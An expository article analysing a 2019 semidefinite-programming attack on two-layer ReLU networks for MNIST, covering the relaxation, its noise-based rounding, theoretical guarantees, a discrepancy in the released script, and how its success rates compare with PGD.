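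The SDP is also loose because it limits how much each pixel changes but does not keep x_i + z_i between 0 and 1. The script only clips the pixels afterwards. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the SDP's objective counts gains from making black pixels darker than black. The input constraint in the SDP of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang could remove this slack. It confines the vector for a pixel's value to a ball whose centre lies on the line through u₀, at the midpoint of the pixel's allowed interval, and whose radius is half the interval's length. For a black pixel and δ = 0.3, the radius would be 0.15 instead of 0.3.

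For the network that Awasthi and colleagues attacked, the table has one row for u₀, 784 for the pixels and 1024 for the hidden units. The script also assigns vectors to the lowering units, with coefficients of zero. The table therefore has 1809 rows and columns, or about 1.6 million distinct entries.

### The one-input network again

Here the SDP is small enough to solve by hand. Both hidden units are raising, so there are no slack variables, and their inputs are t and −t, so a single y serves for both. Substituting t = 0.2 + z gives

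1.5yz + 0.3y − 0.5z − 1.4,

and the SDP is

maximise 1.5 (v · u) + 0.3 (v · u₀) − 0.5 (u · u₀) − 1.4, where u and v have length at most 1 and u₀ has length 1.

The best v points in the direction of u + 0.2u₀, so the first two terms add up to 1.5 times the length of that vector. Only two facts about u now matter: its component along u₀, call it c, and its squared length, call it s. In terms of these the problem is

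maximise 1.5 √(s + 0.4c + 0.04) − 0.5c − 1.4, where c² ≤ s ≤ 1.

If u were an ordinary number z, then c would be z, s would be z², and the square root would be |z + 0.2|. The relaxation lets c and s vary separately, as long as s is at least c².

The objective increases with s, so s = 1 at the maximum. The slope in c is then 0.3/√(1.04 + 0.4c) − 0.5. The square root lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first term is at most 0.375 and the slope is always negative. The maximum is therefore at c = −1, where the value is 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.4 = 0.3. A vector of length 1 whose component along u₀ is −1 must be −u₀. This vector lies on the line, so it corresponds to z = −1. The network's margin there is also 0.3, and since the SDP maximum is an upper bound, no other perturbation can give a larger margin.

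The table follows c from one end to the other with s held at 1, next to the true margin at z = c.

| c | SDP objective | True margin at z = c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 0.13 | −1.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.22 | −0.70 |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two columns agree at the ends, where u lies on the line. In between, the true margin falls before it rises, so PGD starting from z = 1 would have to lose 1.2 of margin before gaining any. The SDP objective rises all the way across because the vector rotates from u₀ to −u₀ without ever getting shorter. In that objective, a concave square root replaces the V-shaped |t|.

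Something similar happens at PGD's starting point. At z = 0 both s and c are zero, and c can't move until s does. Raising s to 1 while c stays at 0 lifts the objective from −1.1 to 0.13. In effect this makes the change as large as possible without choosing a direction. Only then does the slope in c settle the direction, and it points left. PGD's first step has to follow the slope at z = 0, which points right. (A real SDP solver takes its own route through the candidates. The problem is convex, so the route doesn't affect the maximum it reaches.)

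The SDP is no harder to solve for the 20-pixel network from the previous section, where PGD had about a 1 in 90 million chance of succeeding from a random start. Each pixel has its own pair of hidden units and nothing couples the pixels, so the SDP splits into 20 copies of this one-pixel problem. Each copy has its maximum at the left end, and together these maxima give the corner with the margin of 0.2.

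Both examples are easy for the SDP because the two ends of each V have clearly different heights. If the output weights of the one-input network are changed from 1 and 2 to 1.2 and 1.8, both ends have a margin of 0.14. The SDP maximum is then 0.17, reached at c = −0.1 with s = 1. The vector at this maximum is almost perpendicular to u₀ and doesn't correspond to either end, so the attack needs a rounding step to turn it into a perturbation.

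### Ten classes

Each SDP targets one wrong class, because v depends on that class, so a full attack on one image takes nine SDPs. Each new image needs its own nine, because c₂, β and c₀ depend on x. Awasthi and colleagues report about 200 seconds per SDP on a standard desktop computer. At that rate, one image takes half an hour, and all 10,000 MNIST test images would take about 208 days.

They therefore solved one SDP per image, for the class with the second-highest score before any perturbation, and ran the attack on random subsets of the test images. The script's loop over wrong classes is set to run only once. The runner-up is a sensible guess because its margin starts closest to zero, but another class may have a margin that can rise further. As they point out, their success counts therefore underestimate what the full attack would find. The script uses the runner-up only to guide the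 search, and accepts a perturbed image if the network picks any wrong class.

### One SDP per image, or one for all images

Raghunathan and colleagues computed the certificates in *Certified Defenses* with an earlier SDP for two-layer networks, which avoids most of this computation because it doesn't involve the image. They start from the margin at the unperturbed image and add δ times the steepest slope the network could have, where the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. To bound that slope, they let every hidden unit be on, off or anything in between, even in combinations that no image would produce. This gives a quadratic problem that depends only on the weights, which they relax with vectors.

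Ten classes form 45 pairs, so a network needs 45 SDPs. For a network with 500 hidden units, each SDP took roughly 10 minutes and the full set about 8 hours. After that, bounding the margins for a new image takes only a single run of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues could also add the bound to the training loss, which would be impractical if every image needed its own SDP.

Awasthi and colleagues describe their SDP as strictly stronger and expect it to give better certificates. The only reason they state is that it depends on the image. Their SDP is at least never weaker, by the triangle inequality. For a raising unit, |c₂ₖ + A_k · z| is at most |c₂ₖ| + |A_k · z|, and for a lowering unit, −|β_k + B_k · z| is at most −|β_k| + |B_k · z|. Making both replacements in problem (18) gives the earlier quadratic problem, because the parts without z add up to the margin at the unperturbed image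 and the parts with z no longer involve the image. The same two inequalities also hold for the vectors.

On the one-input network, the replacement changes the margin to −1.1 + 1.5|z| − 0.5z, which raises its maximum from 0.3 to 0.9. The earlier bound assumes that the margin rises at a rate of 2 all the way from z = 0 to z = −1. But the margin falls by 0.2 between z = 0 and z = −0.2, where the bound assumes it rises by 0.4. This accounts for the whole difference of 0.6.

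The image matters even more for an attack than for a certificate. The same network also correctly classifies a second image, with t = 0.8 + z and a margin of −0.5. The earlier SDP again gives z = −1, where the margin is −0.9 and the attack fails. The 2019 SDP has a maximum of 0.5 at z = 1, so the attack succeeds. A comment in the script describes a "naive" image-independent attack, which would maximise the size of Wz and need only one SDP, but the code beneath it solves the full problem.

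The earlier bound is loose partly because it uses vectors and partly because it ignores the image, treating every on-off combination of hidden units as possible. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) prove in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* that the vectors inflate the slope bound by at most a factor of K_G, a constant from functional analysis whose exact value is unknown but which is below 1.783. The looseness from ignoring the image has no such limit. Suppose two hidden units have the same input, b + z, and output weights of +1 and −1. They always cancel, so the margin never changes. At δ = 0.3, the earlier bound still allows the margin to rise by 0.3, whatever b is, because it treats one unit as on and the other as off. The 2019 SDP allows a rise of 0.15 if b is 0, where the units are about to switch, and only 0.0225 if b is 1.

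Awasthi and colleagues didn't measure the difference on real networks, but an existing measurement can be used instead. The second SDP from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang also depends on the image, but it encodes a ReLU differently. It treats the output o of a unit with input t as a separate variable, with the constraints o ≥ 0, o ≥ t and o(o − t) = 0. In vector form, the last constraint makes o perpendicular to o − w, so o lies on a sphere with w as a diameter. The largest component along u₀ on that sphere is (|w| + w · u₀)/2, which is the output of a raising unit in the 2019 SDP. For a lowering unit, the other two constraints make the smallest component max(0, w · u₀), which also matches the 2019 SDP. The two SDPs therefore have the same maximum for one hidden layer and the same box, although the earlier one also extends to deeper networks.

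Raghunathan and colleagues compared this second SDP with their first on 1,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1, using two networks with 500 hidden units each:

| Images at radius 0.1 | Network trained on the image-independent bound | Network trained on a linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|
| Not certified by the image-independent SDP | 35% | 93% |
| Not certified by the image-dependent SDP | 20% | 20% |
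| Misclassified under PGD | 15% | 18% |

The image-independent bound is useful only on the network trained to make it small. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this to the bound covering the entire input space, while a network may have small gradients only near realistic images. The image-dependent SDP comes close to the PGD figure on both networks, so PGD could have missed an adversarial example at this radius for at most 5% of the images on the first network and 2% on the second.

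## How does the solution become a perturbed image, and what is guaranteed?

An SDP solver returns a matrix of inner products between vectors, but an attacker needs one number per pixel. Usually some of the vectors do not lie on the line through u₀, so the attack has to round them to numbers.

Keeping only each vector's component along u₀ yields a perturbation but can discard most of the SDP solution. In the version of the one-input network with output weights of 1.2 and 1.8, the SDP maximum is 0.17 and the vector has length 1, but its component along u₀ is only −0.1. Using that component as the perturbation z gives a margin of −1.18, which is worse for the attacker than the unperturbed image's margin of −1.06.

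### Rounding with random noise

Awasthi and colleagues keep that component and add random noise in place of the part that leaves the line. Write c_i for the component of pixel i's vector along u₀, and u_i^⊥ for the rest of the vector, which is perpendicular to u₀. Draw a random vector ζ whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The change in pixel i is then

ẑ_i = c_i + u_i^⊥ · ζ.

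In the example above, this gives z = −0.1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.995. After clipping to the range from −1 to 1, about 37% of draws are close enough to one end to give a positive margin, so a handful of draws will almost certainly include an adversarial example.

With one pixel, any noise of that size would have worked. With many pixels, the SDP solution matters because every pixel uses the same ζ. Pixels move together when their perpendicular parts point the same way, and in opposite directions when those parts are opposed. Suppose a hidden unit gives each of 784 pixels a weight of 0.01, and the radius is 0.1. If all the pixels move together, a typical draw shifts the unit's input by 0.78. If they move independently, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.03.

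The two-variable problem from the first section, g(a, b) = −a − b − ab, shows what the noise does to the objective. Its SDP solution has three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. The vectors for a and b both have a component of −1/2 along u₀, and their perpendicular parts have length 0.87 and point in opposite directions. One Gaussian number ξ therefore determines both variables:

a = −0.5 + 0.87ξ, b = −0.5 − 0.87ξ, and g = 0.75 + 0.75ξ².

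| ξ | a | b | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.58 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −1.37 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.23 | −2.23 | 3.75 |

The average of ξ² is 1, so the average of g is 3/2, which equals the SDP maximum. But the true maximum inside the box is 1, so every draw that reaches 3/2 lies outside the box. A draw reaches 3/2 only when |ξ| ≥ 1, which happens 32% of the time, and the smallest such draw moves one variable to −1.37.

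### The guarantee for quadratic classifiers

The same thing happens with any quadratic, and Awasthi and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for classifiers that output the sign of a degree-2 polynomial in the pixels (degree-2 polynomial threshold functions). The attack margin of such a classifier is a quadratic g(z), so the SDP needs no reformulation.

Most approximation algorithms stay inside the box and accept a somewhat lower value. This doesn't help an attacker, because a margin has a constant term and any loss of value can change its sign. For example, a search that gets 90% of the way from −10 to 0.1 ends at −0.91, which is still negative, so it hasn't found an adversarial example. Awasthi and colleagues therefore require the full value and enlarge the box instead. The proof has three steps.

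First, the average value of g over the random draws equals the SDP maximum. The mean of ẑ_i is c_i = u_i · u₀. The mean of ẑ_i ẑ_j is c_i c_j + u_i^⊥ · u_j^⊥, because the terms with a single noise factor average to zero, and this sum equals u_i · u_j. Since g is quadratic, it contains only constants, single variables and products of two variables, and the average of each equals its value in the SDP solution.

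Second, the chance that a draw does at least as well as the average is at least some positive constant, however many pixels there are. This holds because g is a polynomial of degree 2 in Gaussian numbers. Other random quantities, such as a lottery ticket's payout, can fall below their average almost every time. Repeated draws therefore make failure as unlikely as one wants.

Third, pixels are very unlikely to go far outside the box. Each ẑ_i is Gaussian, with a mean between −δ and δ and a standard deviation of at most δ. With high probability, the largest of n such pixel changes is at most a constant times δ√(log n) in absolute value.

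Together these steps give the theorem. For a quadratic classifier, an image with n pixels, a radius δ and any failure probability η, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − η, does at least one of two things:

- it finds an adversarial example in which no pixel changes by more than Cδ√(log n), where C is a fixed constant;
- it certifies that no adversarial example exists within δ.

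A negative SDP maximum is the certificate. If the maximum is positive, rounding finds a point with at least that value, so the margin there is also positive. For linear classifiers, the best perturbation from the first section solves the problem exactly, and no enlargement is needed.

With 784 pixels, one draw stays within 4.1 times the radius at least 95% of the time. At a radius of 0.3, that enlarged radius is more than 1, the whole range from black to white, so a guarantee of finding an adversarial example within it is not very useful. At a radius of 0.01, the enlarged radius would be about 0.04, which is still a small change.

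### Why a much smaller factor is unlikely

Maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard, so every polynomial-time algorithm needs the enlargement unless P = NP. If a quadratic contains only products of two different variables, dividing every variable by γ divides its value by γ². Finding the full value in a box enlarged by a factor γ is therefore as hard as finding a value within a factor γ² of the best in the original box. Computer scientists have studied this second problem for decades under the name quadratic programming. Their best polynomial-time algorithms come within a factor of order log n, which corresponds to an enlargement factor of order √(log n).

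Awasthi and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Arora, Berger and others that rules out a factor of (log n)^c for some constant c above zero, assuming that NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, which are slower than polynomial ones but far faster than exponential ones. The attack's radius therefore has to grow by a factor of at least (log n)^(c/2). The theorem leaves a gap between this bound and √(log n), but known examples where SDPs of this kind are loose suggest that √(log n) may be the right factor.

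A similar lower bound holds for training. Awasthi and colleagues show how to use their attack to learn a robust quadratic classifier. The unknowns are the polynomial's coefficients, and each perturbed training image that must keep its label adds one linear constraint on them. The algorithm picks coefficients, runs the attack to search for a perturbed image that violates a constraint, and uses that constraint to correct the coefficients. If some quadratic classifier makes no errors within δ, this procedure finds one with few errors within a radius smaller than δ by a factor of order √(log n).

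The lower bound starts from a quadratic xᵀAx that is hard to maximise. The data have an extra input, w, and the intended classifier is the sign of xᵀAx − w. Awasthi and colleagues construct about n² labelled points that force any quadratic classifier that labels them correctly to have coefficients close to the intended ones. A single point would not be enough, because a classifier that always outputs that point's label is robust on it. One of the points has x = 0 and w = 2δ. A perturbation can lower w to δ, so the classifier is robust there only if xᵀAx stays below about δ for every x in the box. Deciding whether a robust classifier exists then amounts to estimating the maximum of xᵀAx.

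Let h be a factor within which quadratic programming is NP-hard to approximate. If NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time learner can lose less than a factor of order √h in the radius. RP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with one-sided error. Under the same assumption, a second theorem shows that it is hard even to get the robust error below 1/4 when the learner may not lose any radius. Both results apply only to learners that output a quadratic classifier, a limitation that two of the paper's reviewers pointed out.

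### A safe image with a positive SDP maximum

A small network shows the enlargement at work. It has two inputs, which are both 0 in the original image, and the attack margin is

|z₁ + z₂| + |z₁ − z₂| − 2.4, with a radius of 1.

Each absolute value takes two hidden units, because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). The two absolute values add up to twice the larger of |z₁| and |z₂|. The true maximum is therefore 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so no adversarial example exists.

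In the SDP, z₁ and z₂ become vectors u₁ and u₂ of length at most 1, and the two absolute values become the lengths of u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, which are the diagonals of the parallelogram with sides u₁ and u₂. The squares of these two lengths add up to at most 4, so the sum of the lengths is largest when the parallelogram is a square with diagonals of length √2. The SDP maximum is therefore 2√2 − 2.4 ≈ 0.43. If u₁ and u₂ had length 1 and lay on one line, the diagonals would have lengths 2 and 0.

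If the solver returns two vectors that are perpendicular to each other and to u₀, the rounded z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian numbers, and 41% of draws give a positive margin. All of these draws lie outside the box, and clipping them to radius 1 lowers the margin to −0.4. The true maximum margin in a box of radius r is 2r − 2.4, so an attack becomes possible once r exceeds 1.2, and the margin reaches the SDP's value of 0.43 at r = √2.

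### Noise in a ReLU network

Both hidden pairs in this example raise the margin. Lowering units are what stop the quadratic theorem from carrying over to ReLU networks in general. (These are the hidden units whose absolute values enter the margin with a minus sign.)

Suppose a unit's input in the SDP solution has a component c along u₀ and a perpendicular part of length s. For a raising unit, the SDP uses √(c² + s²) as the input's absolute value. Rounding replaces the input with a Gaussian random number with mean c and standard deviation s, whose absolute value is on average at least 80% of the SDP's value.

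For a lowering unit, the SDP subtracts just |c| because the constraint on the slack variable r_k involves only the components along u₀. Noise makes the average absolute value larger than |c|, so the network subtracts more than the SDP on average. For example, if c is 0, the SDP subtracts nothing, while the network subtracts an average of 0.8s.

The rounding in Awasthi and colleagues makes this loss bigger. In problem (18), a pixel change z_i may exceed δ if one accepts a larger box. But y_k, the variable for a raising unit, has to stay between −1 and 1, because outside that range y_k · t could exceed |t| and the formula would overstate the margin. They therefore use two noise scales:

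ẑ_i = c_i + (1/ε) · u_i^⊥ · ζ, and ŷ_k = (v_k · u₀) + ε · v_k^⊥ · ζ,

where ε is of order 1/√(log m) and m is the number of raising units. The factors ε and 1/ε cancel in every product ŷ_k ẑ_i, so the average of the bilinear term is still what the SDP gives. The smaller noise keeps ŷ_k close to its allowed range. The price is that the noise in the pixels, and with it the extra amount that the lowering units subtract, grows by a factor of 1/ε.

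In some networks, this loss eliminates the entire gain. The two hidden units from the previous section always cancel, so no perturbation changes their margin. Yet at a radius of 0.3, the SDP allows the margin to rise by 0.15 when both units are about to switch. If the margin starts at −0.1, the SDP maximum is 0.05, so the SDP gives no certificate even though no box of any size contains an adversarial example. A guarantee like the one for quadratic classifiers therefore can't hold for this SDP on all two-layer ReLU networks.

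Awasthi and colleagues say they can prove a guarantee under certain regularity conditions on the SDP solution, but they call this unsatisfactory because one has to solve the SDP for an image to find out whether the guarantee covers it. They would prefer a condition on the network's weights, and leave that as an open problem. The version they submitted to NeurIPS did contain a conditional theorem. According to a reviewer's summary, it required a constraint on either the network's last layer or the SDP solution, and the reviewer felt unable to judge how reasonable the assumptions were.

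*Learning under Adversarial Resilience* (Dutta, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, is more confident in its introduction, which calls the condition "natural" and says it holds in practice. The method chapter repeats that such a guarantee is unsatisfactory, and the experiments chapter gives no measurement of the condition, so for now the attack on ReLU networks is a heuristic. The released script computes the squared length of every pixel's vector and of its perpendicular part, which would be a starting point for checking the condition, but it doesn't save them to a file.

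### What the released script does

The rounding in *full_sdp_attack_pgdfail.py* is simpler than the formula above, since it never computes ŷ. Once the pixel changes are fixed, running the network gives the true scores, and only the proof needs explicit values for y. The script works like this:

1. Multiply the radius δ by a factor α below 1 (0.2 in the script) and solve the SDP for this smaller box.
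2. Factor the solution matrix to recover one vector per pixel.
3. Go through 22 values of the noise scale ε, from 0.00001 to 0.4. For each one, draw up to 100 random vectors and compute the pixel changes.
4. Clip every change to the true radius, from −δ to δ, and every pixel of the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Run the network on the result, and stop as soon as it picks a wrong class.

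The script tries at most 2,200 perturbed images per SDP. This takes far less time than solving the SDP, because each try runs a small network only once.

The noise scales cover two different kinds of rounding. At a radius of 0.3, the shrunken radius is 0.06, so no pixel's vector is longer than 0.06. The smallest ε multiplies the noise by 100,000, so clipping moves almost every pixel to one end of its interval, and only the sign of its change matters. Goemans and Williamson also rounded by sign in their SDP for splitting a network, using the sign to assign each point to one of two groups. The largest ε multiplies the noise by 2.5, which gives pixel changes with a standard deviation of at most 0.15. At least about 95% of these changes stay inside the radius without clipping.

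One line of the script doesn't match the published formula. The component c_i should enter each pixel change at its full value in every draw. But the line that computes it reads the wrong block of the factored matrix, which contains only zeros. The component therefore enters only through the noise, multiplied by a random number g₀ that all the pixels share:

ẑ_i = (1/ε) · (c_i g₀ + u_i^⊥ · ζ).

A negative g₀, which occurs in half the draws, reverses every component along u₀. This can waste the draw, but it can also help when shrinking the radius has made the SDP solution point the wrong way. In the original one-input network, the SDP at the full radius of 1 finds the adversarial example, z = −1. With α = 0.2, the box runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Neither hidden unit switches inside that box, and the SDP solution is z = 0.2, which is in the same wrong direction that PGD takes. The published formula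 returns 0.2 in every draw because the vector has no perpendicular part to add noise to, so the attack fails. The script multiplies 0.2 by g₀/ε and clips the result. For the small values of ε, this almost always gives 1 or −1, with equal probability, so the script finds the adversarial example within a few draws.

The example exaggerates this effect because a single input can move in only two directions. In a network with 784 inputs, the exact opposite of a bad direction is seldom a good one. Awasthi and colleagues say they use α to keep the rounded changes small, but the example shows that it also has another effect. As α approaches zero, hidden units stop switching inside the shrunken box, and the SDP reduces to following the slope at the original image.

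Any adversarial example the script finds is valid, however loose the relaxation is and whatever mistakes the rounding contains, because the script tests the network itself on an image that stays within both the true radius and the pixel range. When the script finds nothing, the SDP value can't settle whether the image is safe. A negative value certifies only the shrunken box, with a radius of 0.06 instead of 0.3, and only for the one wrong class that the script considered.

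### What counts as a success

Awasthi and colleagues define adversarial examples so that the perturbation must change the network's prediction. Their definition of robust error, which they use for training, instead depends on whether the prediction on the perturbed image differs from the given label. During review, one reviewer objected that the two criteria differ and that the paper didn't make clear which results used which.

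Suppose a network classifies a 4 as a 9, and a perturbation makes it classify the image correctly. Under the first definition, the perturbed image is an adversarial example, even though the perturbation corrected an error. The reviewer's other example was a classifier that is right about every possible input. If it assigns more than one label across those inputs, some perturbation will change its prediction when large enough perturbations are allowed, even though it never makes a mistake. The reviewer added that some earlier hardness results, which Awasthi and colleagues compared with their own, use a third definition, based on the true label of the perturbed image.

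Awasthi and colleagues replied that their attack algorithms work under either of the first two definitions, and that they had defined adversarial examples by a changed prediction for simplicity. This is mathematically correct, since the algorithm only needs to know which sign to push the margin towards. The reviewer accepted the reply and raised the score from 5 to 6, but asked them to state two conditions explicitly: the classifier is right about the original image, and the true label stays the same throughout the box. The conference accepted the paper on the understanding that Awasthi and colleagues would make such changes.

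In a note in the published version of their paper, Awasthi and colleagues state that all the guarantees assume a true labelling function that is constant within δ of every image, and that the training algorithm always forces the classifier to label the unperturbed training images correctly. They also concede that the choice of definition matters when no perfectly robust classifier exists.

The true label is assumed to stay the same only within distance δ, but the theorem for quadratic classifiers may return an example several times further away. The true label could have changed at that distance, so the classifier's new answer might be correct. The attack on ReLU networks avoids this problem by clipping to the true radius. The script uses the wrong-label definition, since it compares the network's answer with the correct digit. For images that the network originally classified correctly,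 the two definitions give the same result.

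## How often does each method succeed on the same images?

Awasthi and colleagues compared the two attacks on a single two-layer network with 1024 hidden units, adversarially trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The network correctly classifies 82.32% of the test images without perturbation and 31.7% under PGD at the same radius.

They split the test images according to whether PGD had succeeded, then ran the SDP attack on random samples from both groups:

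| Images at radius 0.3 | Sample | SDP attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-pass | 6 batches of 50 | 297 of 300 (99%) |
| PGD-fail | 8 batches of 100 | 244 of 800 (30.5%) |

The comparison depends on the PGD-pass row. An attack that is no stronger than PGD but fails on different images would still break some PGD-fail images, so it would look like an improvement if tested only on those. But it would also miss a similar number of PGD-pass images, whereas the SDP attack missed 3 out of 300.

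### From the samples to the whole test set

Awasthi and colleagues did not turn these counts into a new estimate of robust accuracy, but the samples allow one. MNIST has 10,000 test images, and the network gets 8,232 of them right before any attack. The released script draws its sample from a list of 3,179 PGD-fail images, which fits the 31.7%. That leaves 5,053 images on which PGD turned a right answer into a wrong one. Applying the two success rates to the two groups gives roughly this:

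| Estimated number of test images | SDP attack succeeds | SDP attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeds | 5,000 | 50 | 5,050 |
| PGD fails | 970 | 2,210 | 3,180 |
| Total | 5,970 | 2,260 | 8,230 |

Both attacks fail on about 2,210 images, so the estimate of the network's robust accuracy falls from 31.7% to about 22%. The SDP attack alone would give an estimate of 22.6%.

The SDP attack succeeds on 30% of the images where PGD failed, which is different from PGD's own failure rate. In the table, at least one of the attacks breaks about 6,020 images, and PGD missed 970 of those, or 16%.

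How far could the sampling be off? With 244 successes in 800 random draws, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 27% to 34%. That puts the accuracy left by both attacks between 21% and 23%. The eight batches agreed with one another slightly better than chance would predict: their standard deviation was 2.87 images, where random draws of this size give about 4.6. With so few batches, that isn't remarkable. (The paper's table has a mean of 30.6 successes per batch, although 244 divided by 8 is 30.5. A difference of one image would explain it.)

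The interval accounts only for the random choice of test images. Because the experiment used only one network, the interval doesn't include variation between training runs. A second network with the same design but different random starting weights could give a noticeably different success rate.

The true robust accuracy could also be far below 22%. Awasthi and colleagues report no certificates for this network, so their results don't rule out adversarial examples for any of the 2,210 surviving images.

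### The smaller radius

They repeated the comparison at a radius of 0.01, where PGD succeeded on only 138 test images. This was few enough to run the SDP attack on all of them, and it succeeded every time. PGD failed on far too many images to do the same for that group, so they attacked the 100 with the smallest gap between the network's highest and second-highest scores. The SDP attack succeeded on 45 of these.

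The 45% comes from 100 images that Awasthi and colleagues picked because they looked easiest to break, while the 30% comes from a random sample, so the two rates don't show that the attack works better at the smaller radius. If they attacked the same network as before, the PGD-fail group at this radius has about 8,090 images, and these 100 are the 1.2% closest to a wrong answer. If the attack failed on all the others, the success rate for the whole group would be 0.6%. The actual rate is unknown because they didn't run the SDP attack on the rest.

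(It probably was the same network. The conference paper describes running PGD on "the network" with the smaller radius, while Awasthi and colleagues write in the longer version only that they repeated the same methodology. The count of 138 also fits the assumption behind the estimates above, that the PGD-pass group leaves out images the network got wrong from the start. This network gets 1,768 images wrong without any attack, so a group that included them could not be as small as 138.)

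The share of known breakable images that PGD missed is a fairer comparison between the two radii. At 0.01, PGD missed at least 45 of 183, or 25%, compared with 16% at 0.3. Awasthi and colleagues describe the result at 0.01 as a 1.33-fold advantage (183 divided by 138). The ratio at 0.3 is about 1.19. However, the 45 extra images at 0.01 lower accuracy only from 80.9% to 80.5%.

Oddly, PGD misses a larger share at the smaller radius. Fewer hidden units can switch in a smaller box, so if separate peaks were PGD's main problem, it would probably do better at 0.01. Something else, such as its loss or its settings, may have limited PGD.

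### Did PGD get a fair test?

The experiment put the SDP attack at a disadvantage by having it target only the runner-up class, while untargeted PGD can end up in any of the nine incorrect classes. An SDP attack targeting another class might have succeeded on some of the 556 sampled images that survived both attacks, and on the three PGD-pass images that the SDP attack missed.

Other choices put PGD at a disadvantage, and their effect is harder to bound. The numbers of steps and restarts PGD used are not reported, so a second PGD run might have succeeded on some of the images where only the SDP attack did.

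There is a yardstick for how much this can matter. Alongside their 2017 paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, invited other researchers to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network at the same radius of 0.3, and kept a public leaderboard until 2022. These are some of its entries, with the share of survivors worked out from the accuracies:

| Attack on the challenge network | Accuracy left | Share of single-run survivors broken |
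|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 3.1% |
| Best attack on the leaderboard (2021) | 88.00% | 4.9% |

Restarts alone closed about two thirds of the gap between a single PGD run and the best submitted attack. If they helped as much on the 2019 network, PGD with restarts would find most of the adversarial examples that the SDP attack found and PGD missed. But there is no good reason to assume they would, because the benefit varies a lot between networks. Doldo and colleagues gained almost nothing from restarts on theirs. They defend plain PGD as the default attack but still recommend evaluating a network with more than one tool.

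A stronger gradient attack might also have closed much of the gap. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) describes one that takes account of which ReLUs are on and off. On an MNIST network trained adversarially, it succeeded on 27.93% of images, while PGD succeeded on 4.92%. Even if it broke every image that PGD broke, it must also have broken at least 24% of the images where PGD failed. That is not far from 30%, and the method doesn't use a semidefinite program. The network was different, so the method might not have matched the SDP attack in 2019, but a gap of this size over PGD is not by itself evidence that one needs a convex relaxation.

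The two attacks also differ in computing time. A PGD step on this network needs roughly 3.3 million additions and multiplications, so a computer that does ten billion a second could run 40-step PGD about 15,000 times in the 200 seconds that one SDP takes. Those restarts might not have succeeded on any more images, since restarts can be useless, as the 20-pixel example showed. But Awasthi and colleagues report no such run, so their experiment doesn't show how the attacks compare when given equal time.

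### How much comes from the SDP itself?

The SDP attack differs from PGD in two ways unrelated to semidefinite programming. It targets the margin of one promising class, whereas PGD with the cross-entropy loss follows a mixture of the margins for all nine incorrect classes. It also gets many more tries, up to 2,200 per image in the released script, while PGD usually checks only the final image of each run.

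The factor α, by which the attack shrinks the box before solving the SDP, also matters here. Awasthi and colleagues give α as 0.07 for the radius of 0.3 and 0.2 for the radius of 0.01, so the attack solved the SDP over boxes of radius 0.021 and 0.002. The second radius is about half of one grey level in an 8-bit image.

The SDP may have had little advantage over gradient attacks in so small a box. Suppose a hidden unit's 784 weights have an average size of 0.05. Changing all the pixels together can then shift the unit's input by up to 0.82 in the box of radius 0.021, but by only 0.08 in the box of radius 0.002. If few units switch on or off within that range, the SDP returns little more than the slope at the original image, which any gradient attack can compute in a fraction of a second.

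So the 45 new examples at radius 0.01 may come more from the choice of target and the number of tries than from the relaxation. The result at 0.3 is better evidence for the SDP because more units can switch in the larger box, though the same doubt applies to some extent. A control would separate the explanations by running a gradient attack on the runner-up's margin, with the same 2,200 tries per image, and counting how many of the 244 and the 45 it finds. This would take minutes, but nobody seems to have done it.

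Anyone repeating the experiment will also have to choose between two values of α. The paper gives 0.07 for a radius of 0.3, but the released script uses 0.2, even though its list of 3,179 images is for the same radius. With 0.2, the SDP covers a box almost three times as wide. The script may be an earlier or later version than the one used for the published table, so its success rate might not be 30%.

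### One small, weak network

An accuracy of 82.32% is poor for unperturbed MNIST digits. The two-layer network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained to resist perturbations of radius 0.1 got about 96% right. Training for a radius of 0.3 is much harder, and this network lost a lot of accuracy without gaining much robustness. PGD still fooled it on more than half of all test images.

This probably makes the 30% larger than it would be for a better network. If a network only barely classifies many images correctly under attack, PGD will push a lot of them almost to the decision boundary, and a slightly better search is enough to push them across. A network with larger margins has fewer such images. For example, years of submissions broke only 4.9% of the images that survived a single PGD run on the leaderboard network. That network is convolutional, so the 2019 attack can't run on it without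 changes, and we don't know how the SDP would have ranked.

The best check on the SDP attack would have been an exact solver. Given enough time, such a solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Running one on the 556 images that survived both attacks could have shown whether the SDP attack had found nearly all the adversarial examples or only a small part of them. A conference reviewer of Awasthi and colleagues' paper suggested a comparison with solvers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) or mixed-integer programming (MIP), which "usually do better than PGD but are also slower", but the published paper doesn't include one. The same reviewer thought the results promising but was mainly concerned about the amount of computation required, and another felt unable to judge how meaningful the experiments were.

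### What a full run would cost

Awasthi and colleagues measured the 200 seconds per SDP on a desktop computer with a four-core Intel i5-4590 processor. At that rate, the 1,338 SDPs behind the published table take about three days. Running the attack on all 3,179 PGD-fail images at radius 0.3 would take a little over a week with one SDP per image, and about 66 days with one for each of the nine wrong classes.

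The 66 days are a worst case, because the attack can move on to the next image as soon as it succeeds for one class. Each SDP is independent of the others, so ten such desktops could finish in a week. For a network of this size, computing time explains why the researchers sampled in 2019, but it is no longer much of an obstacle to repeating the experiment properly.

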